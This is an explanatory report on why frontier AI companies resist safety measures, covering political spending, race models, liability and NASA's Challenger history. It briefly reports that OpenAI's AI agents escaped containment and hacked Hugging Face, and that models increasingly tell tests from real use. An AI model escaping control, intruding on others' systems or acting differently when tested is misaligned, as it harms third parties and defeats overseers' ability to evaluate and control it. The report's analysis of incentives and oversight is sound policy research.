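# Why established AI developers and their norms resist changes made for safety

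## What counts as resistance, and who the incumbent developers are

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they largely decide for themselves how to keep those systems from doing harm. They can choose from safety practices such as testing before release, outside audits, incident reporting and rules for when to pause. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. Research in economics, sociology and political science offers several explanations for why leading companies in a field often decline to adopt a safety practice, adopt it in name only, drop it later or fight a law that would require it. A good explanation also has to account for why some AI companies have made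 real sacrifices for safety and lobbied for stricter rules.

OpenAI was connected with both kinds of conduct in October 2026. Its executives were stepping up their public calls for federal safety rules, some months after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped containment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political group to which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million, was meanwhile spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI. OpenAI replied in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that the couple gave in a personal capacity, that it has donated to no super PAC (a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), and that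 no outside group speaks for it. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has given at least $40 million to a group on the other side of the argument.

### The incumbent developers at the end of 2026

An incumbent developer is a company at or near the front of AI development, with the staff, computing power, customers and investors that come with that position. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI clearly qualify; xAI merged in 2026 with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* adds Microsoft, which is OpenAI's largest partner and also sells its own AI tools. The companies also have ties to each other. Google competes with Anthropic and owns about 13.7% of it, and Amazon owns about 14.7%.

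Few newcomers could match the incumbents' capital. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and SpaceX had listed in June at about $1.77 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI vs SpaceX IPO*. OpenAI, still private, was valued at about $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. OpenAI was pitching investors in October on annualised revenue of $50 billion, though that figure is projected from a shorter period and the two companies book some sales differently.

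Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, which is one reason a list of incumbents based on hardware is entirely American. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use. It estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working supply, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Hardware is only one measure of incumbency, though. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, put the best openly downloadable models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

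These companies have small workforces for their value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the company's prospectus, or more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a lack of money can hardly be what limits safety work. Time and the attention of the few people able to do the work look scarcer.

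Incumbents also have ties to government, which can be hostile. One incumbent, Anthropic, kept a restriction on the use of its models in 2026 even though this hurt the company considerably. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to agree that they could use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then named the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

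### Four forms of resistance

Resistance here means not adopting a safety practice, adopting it only on paper, cutting it back or opposing it politically. The word implies nothing about motive or merit. A company that refuses to run a worthless test is resisting, though it may be right to refuse.

Developers can resist safety changes by not adopting methods that already exist. The Singapore group of Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held accountable when they do not. In child safety, one of the group's cases, the science is comparatively mature, but protection lags because common standards are lacking, adoption is slow and users can remove safeguards from a model. A gap between the methods that exist and those companies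 use does not by itself show who decided against a method, or why.

A developer can resist a safety change by adopting it only on paper. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It has little force if the tests finish after the release date or if nobody has the authority to act on a bad result, and neither problem can be detected by counting frameworks. The same doubt applies to the voluntary accord that Brockman and five other technology executives signed with President Trump in 2026, which promises work with "independent auditors". If the auditors see only what a company selects for them, the company will have kept that promise only on paper.

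One form of resistance is cutting back safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned, and moved the work into other research groups.

One form of resistance is opposing rules. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI for a time supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Leading the Future and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal pre-emption, a national law that would stop US states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.

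### Telling resistance from reasoned disagreement

A company may oppose a measure because it thinks the measure is useless, too costly for what it achieves, or damaging to smaller rivals that cannot afford the paperwork. These are all plausible reasons. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes how models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a test required by law might miss a dangerous capability and still produce a certificate. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed. Some opponents give similar reasons. According to Gizmodo, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future said that it favours outside audits of the most advanced models if professionals carry them out, but fears that officials without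 enough AI expertise would make them political or ineffective.

The best evidence of whether that is a reason or an excuse would be what the people concerned believed about audits before they took a public position, but most of that evidence is in private messages. Their conduct gives some clues. A sincere objection to the way a rule works should disappear once lawmakers fix the fault. An organisation that fears inexpert auditors should welcome a bill that sets standards for auditors, and a developer with the same fear could hire good ones without waiting for a bill. If a large company argues that a rule would crush small ones, an exemption for small companies should satisfy it, and the small companies should be making the same complaint. A company that raises a new objection each time lawmakers address the last one is probably not telling them its real concern. Conduct can at most help an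 observer judge whether a company is sincere. Because a sincere objection may be wrong and a self-serving one may be correct, the observer also needs an estimate of the measure's cost and benefit from somebody with no stake in it.

Even close reporting can leave a developer's motives unclear. Some weeks after OpenAI employees voiced disappointment over the Illinois liability bill, the company dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill in the same state. Staff pressure would explain the change, but so would concern for the company's reputation, a real change of mind, or the stated plan of its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, to use state laws as the pattern for a federal one. People involved also disagree about who funds the opposition. The director of Build American AI told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders, but both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied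 it.

### Four families of explanation

**Economic incentives.** Safety work delays a developer's products and loses it sales, while much of the harm from an accident would be an externality, falling on people outside the company. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that slows down alone may also lose its place to competitors. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will take in embedded outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the whole industry does. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that he quotes, Anthropic has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Those commitments would make a long pause painful, whatever the company's leaders thought of the risk. Still, incentives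 do not settle every decision, as the dispute with the Pentagon shows.

**Organisational routine.** An organisation can resist a safety change without anyone weighing profit against safety. People mostly keep working the way they already do, and a new safety practice has to displace part of that routine. Staff can also come to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

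*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (Michael Hannan and John Freeman, 1984) gives the standard account of why established organisations keep their routines. Customers, investors and regulators favour organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for how they used their resources. To do this, an organisation has to reproduce its structure from day to day, with fixed procedures and a common understanding of who decides what, and this makes change slow and costly. Organisations that cannot meet the demand for reliability tend to fail, so the survivors are mostly rigid, and they become more so as they grow older and larger. Hannan and Freeman call this structural inertia, and they count an organisation as inert if it reorganises more slowly than its surroundings change. They also distinguish an organisation's core, which is its mission, form of authority, basic technology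 and marketing strategy, from a periphery of lesser arrangements. Changing the core raises the risk that the organisation fails, even when the new arrangement would have been better, because the organisation temporarily loses the reliability it had built up.

The theory predicts that developers will readily add peripheral safety measures, such as a new team or a published report, but will resist a rule that lets safety staff stop a release. It also predicts that a practice will be hard to remove once it has become routine. The theory is an awkward fit for AI companies, though. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and multiplied its revenue by thirteen in a year, so it doesn't look like an organisation that resists change. Perhaps such companies change almost everything except the cycle of training a stronger model, selling it and raising money for the next.

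John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observed that an organisation's official structure often has little to do with how its members work. Organisations set up departments, procedures and policies because laws, professions and public opinion treat these as signs of a well-run organisation, and having them brings legitimacy and funds. The official rules may then get in the way of the work or conflict with each other. Organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means letting daily practice differ from formal policy. Managers keep goals vague, avoid close inspection and trust that everyone is doing the job. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since participants may believe in the policy and still work around it. Applied to AI, their theory predicts that written safety policies will spread fastest where outsiders want reassurance and cannot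 check results, and that companies will accept a duty to publish a policy more easily than a duty to allow inspection. Anthropic's acceptance of embedded evaluators counts against the second prediction if the evaluators turn out to have real access.

**Shared norms.** A norm is a shared expectation about what is normal or admirable in a field. Breaking one can damage a person's reputation or career even where no law applies. Norms can hinder safety but can also support it, as when OpenAI employees objected to their company's policy positions. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, 1983) examines why organisations in one field become so alike, a process it calls isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell argued that governments and powerful partners press organisations to adopt the same forms. Organisations also copy rivals that appear successful, especially when nobody knows what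 works, because copying is then the safest choice. Finally, people with the same professional training who move between the same employers bring the same idea of good practice with them. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to grow alike even without evidence that the shared form makes them more effective. If they are right, safety frameworks should resemble one another in wording and timing whether or not they reduce risk, and when a leading company abandons a practice, the others should soon come to see it as optional.

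**Political coalitions.** Companies seldom act alone in politics, and a coalition may ask for something different from what any one member wants. The super PAC Leading the Future gets its money largely from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with billions of dollars in AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The firm has long argued against state AI laws, while OpenAI has come to endorse several. The super PAC has had to accommodate both positions, and it endorsed New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after spending millions against the law's sponsor. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described a rival network, Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Coalition explanations include regulatory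 capture, in which industry influence bends policy to serve companies at the public's expense. If these explanations are right, a company's position should shift when its allies' positions do.

An event often fits more than one of the four families. To choose between them, an investigator has to ask why the company acted (motive), by what process (mechanism), how common the conduct is (frequency) and what resulted (effect). These questions call for different kinds of evidence.

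| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models and laboratory games | Mechanism: how incentives alone could produce too little safety | Whether a real company acts for that reason |
| Histories of other industries | Mechanism, and effect over decades | Whether AI will follow the same course |
| Studies of research papers | Frequency of the topics and values that researchers write about | What companies do with the research |
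| Interviews and testimony | Motive and mechanism, as insiders see them | Frequency |
| Scorecards | Frequency of gaps between promises and visible conduct | Motive, and any practice that companies keep private |
| Company case reports | Mechanism in one company, sometimes motive | Frequency |
| Policy studies | Mechanism and frequency of attempts at influence | Effect on the final rule |
| Spending records | Frequency and size of political spending | Motive, and effect on votes |
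| Legislative histories | Effect: which provisions changed, and after whose objections | Motive, and private contacts |

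## Economic models and laboratory games of competition over safety

When an AI company skips a safety test, it saves time and money, but any damage that follows may be an externality, meaning that it falls on others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the victim was a different company. A company that can ignore part of the harm from an accident will usually spend too little on preventing it, even if it has no rivals.

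Competition adds a collective-action problem, a situation in which everybody would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each believes it does better by not cooperating. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adopts this definition from Amanda Askell and colleagues.

### A worked example with two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release similar AI systems, and each has to decide whether to run a full set of safety tests first. The numbers here are invented. If both companies test, each expects a profit of 50. If only one skips the tests, it reaches the market first and expects 80, which leaves 20 for the other. If both skip, neither gains a lead and each expects 50. Each company that skips also causes expected harm of 40 outside the company, and it bears a share b of that harm, between 0 and 1, through lawsuits, fines or lost reputation.

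| The company's choice | Its result if the rival tests | Its result if the rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 50 | 20 |
| Skip | 80 − 40b | 50 − 40b |

Skipping brings in 30 more and costs 40b whether the rival tests or skips (against a rival that skips, it brings in 50 instead of 20). So skipping is the better choice in both cases as long as 40b is less than 30, which means b below 0.75.

At b = 0.25, a company that skips testing pays 10 for the harm it causes. Both companies skip and each ends up with 40, although each would have had 50 if both had tested. Outsiders bear 60 of the total harm of 80. Anthropic's position that it will slow down only if the whole industry does fits a company in this situation. If b is zero, the companies lose nothing when both skip, so they have no reason to want an agreement, and only outsiders would gain from one.

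The threshold depends heavily on how much a company gains by being first. If skipping alone earns 60 and leaves the rival with 40, the advantage of skipping falls from 30 to 10. A company then skips only if b is below 0.25. Liability for accidents raises b but doesn't change the reward for being first, so a large enough reward can still make skipping worthwhile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the pressure to race in a model of AI development into the externality, the contest for first place and the lower weight that companies give to the future.

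### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In the two-company example, a company can only test or skip testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a weak team can beat a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

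The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case lowering its safety only adds ε to the risk of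 disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because capability then decides the race and lowering safety does little to help a team win.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams reduce safety to compensate. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team wins, and it sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes almost no precautions. The model's formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2, meaning that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

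| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors found it surprising that information raises the risk. But when µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

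### Whether rivals can restrain each other

The result about information would weaken the case for AI companies being more open about their progress, but it assumes that each team chooses once and has no chance to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed and slower rate. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may happen that permanently ends both firms' profits.

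If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. In a middle range, they may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would be destroying its own future profits. Patience among the firms and faster safety research both favour restraint, but a race is still possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

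In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by abandoning restraint. AI companies watch each other's releases for years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model than to a race in which each team chooses once. The 2013 result is therefore a weak argument for secrecy in general, although it may describe the last stage of a race, when nobody has time to react.

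Restraint of this kind protects the public only as a by-product of protecting the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. Two firms could therefore rationally accept a risk that everyone else would want them to avoid.

Companies may even race towards something they expect to be bad for them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed. This result agrees with most of the cases Armstrong and his co-authors worked out, and it suggests that breaking up large AI companies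 could make the race more dangerous.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between companies using evolutionary game theory, in which companies copy strategies that have worked well for others. The race lasts a number of development rounds. A safe company pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The probability of a setback is p for a company that never takes precautions, and proportionally lower for one that sometimes does. A company either takes precautions in every round, never takes them, or takes them in the first round and then copies its rival's last move.

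In a short race with a very large final prize, if all companies are unsafe, they finish s times as fast but lose their gains with probability p. They would do better if all were safe whenever p is above 1 − 1/s. Copying leads them to safe conduct only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold is higher because an unsafe company that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

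Regulation helps when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, where the companies would all gain from being safe but drift into unsafe development. Above 0.78, they learn to be safe without a regulator, so a rule has no effect. Below 0.33, unsafe development is more profitable even when everyone does it, so a safety rule lowers the average payoff. In a long race, where income from each round matters more than the final prize, Han and colleagues found some conditions in which a government should encourage companies to take more risks.

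That last conclusion deserves caution because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff among competitors. They show that the thresholds stay the same when a setback also hits the other competitors, but their comparison leaves out harm to people outside the race. If that harm were large, counting it would shrink the range in which regulation does damage, and might remove it. The model also treats companies as equals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) replaced this assumption with networks of companies that differ in influence, and the shape of the network changed the outcome of the race.

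### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a two-company version of this game, with each person acting for one company. They recruited 471 participants online through Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6.

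The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could then lose everything in a setback, and the risk rose with the proportion of unsafe choices. The experimenters set the risk for a player who was always unsafe at 10%, 60% or 90%.

From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The 10% group, which the experimenters added later, was significantly less safe than the other two. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that participants would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but participants were no safer at 90%. The experimenters also measured participants' general willingness to gamble beforehand, and it did not predict their choices.

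The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. That choice carries a setback risk of about 7% if the maximum risk is 60%, and 10% if it is 90%, so the higher maximum makes little difference to a player who wants only a narrow lead.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and in one regression the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices if both had just played safe, but this was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The experiment is therefore better evidence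 that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that they take risks because they are falling behind.

The experiment can't show that competition itself caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game doesn't model harm to others. People playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from executives who answer to investors. Language models aren't an easy substitute for human players, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models followed more extreme policies in the same game.

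### Customers, accidents and the courts

The models mostly treat safety as a cost, but customers may pay for it. Suppose a company in the two-company example loses sales worth 20 when it skips the tests. The advantage of skipping then falls from 30 to 10, and the threshold for b falls from 0.75 to 0.25. A company that would lose 30 or more tests even without liability. Companies could therefore compete on safety, provided that customers care about it and can tell which product is safer.

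*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this possibility for a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. Accidents therefore raise an agency's costs, and an agency with fewer accidents can take business from the others. As a result, competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

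The company that supplies the model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. It benefits from a safer model only to the extent that it can charge the agencies more, and they keep part of the gain. Tsoy finds that the supplier may therefore invest too little. A legal minimum for safety raises investment in the model, but a strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The incumbent developers are suppliers, but they also sell chatbots directly to the public, so they face some of the same pressure as the agencies.

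Tsoy limits the analysis to frequent, lower-impact errors. This limit matters because a travel agency soon notices if its chatbot gives bad advice, but has no practical way to notice that one model is slightly more likely than another to help cause a catastrophe. Most of the victims would not be its customers anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research on many industries and similarly concludes that market pressure adds to the discipline of liability law for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's users, but provides too little discipline for catastrophes that strike third parties.

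An accident would also hurt the company that caused it, which gives every developer a selfish reason for care. But part of that damage would spread. Trout discusses the possibility of an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979, which would harm the reputation of the whole industry. Careful companies would then suffer for a careless one's mistake, and the careless one would bear less than the full loss. (Fear of this has led chemical and nuclear companies to police one another.)

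Liability law could close the gap by making a developer pay for all the harm it causes, but no company can pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets would not cover the damages a court might award. Anthropic's cash reserves would easily cover ordinary accidents, but a catastrophe could cost more than the whole company is worth. If Anthropic, valued at about $1.5 trillion, caused a hypothetical $6 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a quarter of the harm, even if a court held it responsible for everything. A smaller developer would be unable to pay at much lower levels of damage.

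Trout sees the inability to pay as only one of several problems. Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can benefit from the results without sharing the cost. Developers also believe that losing market share could put them out of business, and companies in a young industry full of start-ups tend to be overconfident. These problems can lead even a rich company to take too little care.

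Insurance might help, but a company whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counteract this by charging careless clients more, inspecting them, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research. In other industries, some insurers have spread good safety practice, while others have charged too little to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout favours a narrow legal requirement that leading AI companies insure against catastrophes, preferably with one specialised insurer, and would not let developers meet it through insurers they own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

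### Agreements between rivals

The two companies in the worked example could also solve their problem with an enforceable promise to test. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) makes this harder, because companies also fix prices by promising each other to hold back. Felstead writes that cooperation on AI safety might attract regulators' attention by restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets or spreading commercially sensitive information.

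The risk probably varies widely with the type of agreement. Felstead's list of useful cooperation includes testing each other's models, reporting incidents, sharing computing power for safety work and jointly pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. Two companies that exchange test methods can still compete on everything else, but a joint pause would delay products that customers want to buy, which looks much more like a restriction of output.

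Legal uncertainty can discourage companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. In joint guidelines issued in 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had recognised that competitors sometimes need to work together and that consumers may benefit, but the agencies withdrew those guidelines in 2024. Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to define forms of safety cooperation that are clearly legal.

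Even so, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share safety information in March 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a trial. Antitrust law is therefore a weaker excuse for refusing to share test results than for staying out of a joint pause.

A good reason not to abolish these limits is that an agreement to slow down could spare the incumbent companies the expense of competing as well as reduce the danger. Regulators would have to judge which effect was larger, but the companies hold most of the information needed to do so. Fudenberg and Koh note that when the heads of several AI companies backed a slower pace of development in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbents and their profits.

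### Which assumptions have been measured

Researchers have measured parts of the AI market, including the concentration of computing power and the short lead that frontier models have over openly downloadable ones. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, such a narrow lead pushes the leader to give up safety if the leader knows how narrow it is and cares greatly about who wins. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment adds some evidence about how people, though not companies, respond to a rival.

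The most important numbers in the models are still assumptions. They include the share of the harm a developer would bear, the reward for being first, the enmity between companies and how much each precaution lowers the risk of disaster. Han and colleagues turned to theory partly because data on the AI race were hard to obtain, and their value of 1.5 for the speed of unsafe development doesn't come from any observed company. Some models also leave out choices that real developers have. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes that two competitors are identical and that neither can change the rate of progress in safety by spending more on research.

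These gaps affect the policy conclusions. With a setback risk of 0.5, regulation helps in Han and colleagues' short race if cutting corners makes development one and a half times as fast. If cutting corners makes it three times as fast, the lower threshold rises to 0.67 and the same regulation does harm. The easiest missing number to find is probably the time companies save by skipping tests, since each developer should know how long its own tests have delayed a release.

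## Histories of other industries that resisted or adopted safety measures

Histories of accidents in older industries suggest that companies sometimes skip a precaution without anybody weighing the gain against the risk, because the people in charge no longer think of skipping it as risky. The models of competition assume that somebody does weigh the two. Older industries have also tried some of what AI companies now promise. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators each set up a scheme to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

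### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. The rubber-like O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had let hot gas through. NASA had known for years that hot gas was eroding O-rings in flight. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued against launching because the forecast was below freezing and the O-rings might fail in the cold, but NASA's managers went ahead.

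The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster criticised NASA's decision-making and reported that managers had broken the agency's own rules. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls that this led her to choose the accident as a case of misconduct. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators and her own interviews with people involved. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. She discarded her hypothesis and started again. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains the disaster as a mistake that grew out of ordinary work, through the normalisation of deviance.

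When shuttle engineers found an eroded O-ring in a booster, they looked for the cause and tried a fix, such as heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle then came back safely, so the fix seemed to have worked. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount the warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one. Some were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them again. Others became routine, and engineers took frequent erosion as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted. Each risk assessment also relied partly on the one before, so NASA could accept more and more damage without anybody deciding to lower the standard.

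NASA's original standard required engineers to establish that a flight was safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how pressure from a slipping launch schedule gradually reversed this standard, until anyone who urged delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The engineers at Morton Thiokol had too little data to prove that, although under the original standard a lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

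The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*'s last flight, but that record was weak evidence that it was safe. If one launch in five ended in disaster, 24 safe launches in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so the record was good evidence against a risk that high. If one launch in 25 did, the same run would happen about 38% of the time, so the record was almost no evidence against a risk of 4% per flight.

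Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring erosion before the Challenger disaster, so concealment can't explain why nobody stopped the flights. Diane Vaughan blames what she calls structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work hides how serious a problem is. Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis. NASA's internal safety staff couldn't run their own tests, and an outside safety panel visited only occasionally. NASA did halt flights for dangers it recognised, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. A company that pauses for an obvious danger may therefore still be gradually accepting more risk from a problem its staff have learned to tolerate.

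In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of foam insulation struck it. Foam had broken off on earlier flights too, and engineers had come to accept it. After *Challenger*, NASA had transferred the managers responsible or let them retire early, rewritten its procedures and created a new safety office. But it did not give that office the direct authority that the presidential commission had asked for, and the activities that safety staff oversaw at each space centre still funded them. The second loss suggests that replacing people was not enough. It doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's theory, though, because she worked on the staff of the board that investigated *Columbia*.

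### Drift or calculation

A rival account treats managers as "amoral calculators", who knowingly break rules or endanger people when they expect the benefits to exceed the penalties. Vaughan acknowledges in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that some cases fit this account. Ford executives compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with the monetary value they placed on the lives the redesign would save. In a price-fixing case among heavy electrical equipment makers, executives said they had known their conduct was illegal and harmful.

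Evidence that organizations weigh costs and benefits before committing misconduct is rare, partly because researchers seldom observe the decisions. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which the reviewer found careful weighing in only two. Such calculation may be more common in companies because, unlike public bodies, they have shareholders to satisfy.

Critics of AI companies often compare them to tobacco companies. In 1954 most of the leading American cigarette makers announced that they would pay for research into smoking and health, and for decades afterwards they used apparent scientific disagreement to resist regulation. A 1969 internal memo from one of them, Brown & Williamson, stated that "doubt is our product". Critics draw the comparison because AI companies also fund research on their own technology, but funding research doesn't by itself show an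 intention to mislead. The case against the tobacco companies depended on internal documents, many of which became public through lawsuits. The tobacco companies also denied that their product was dangerous, whereas Anthropic listed human extinction among the risks in its prospectus.

Drift and calculation need different remedies. Higher fines or wider liability should change the behaviour of a manager who calculates, as in the two-company example, where a company tests once it bears enough of the harm. They will have much less effect on managers who sincerely believe that their product is safe. In that case, it would help more to have people outside the project who can run their own tests and stop a release.

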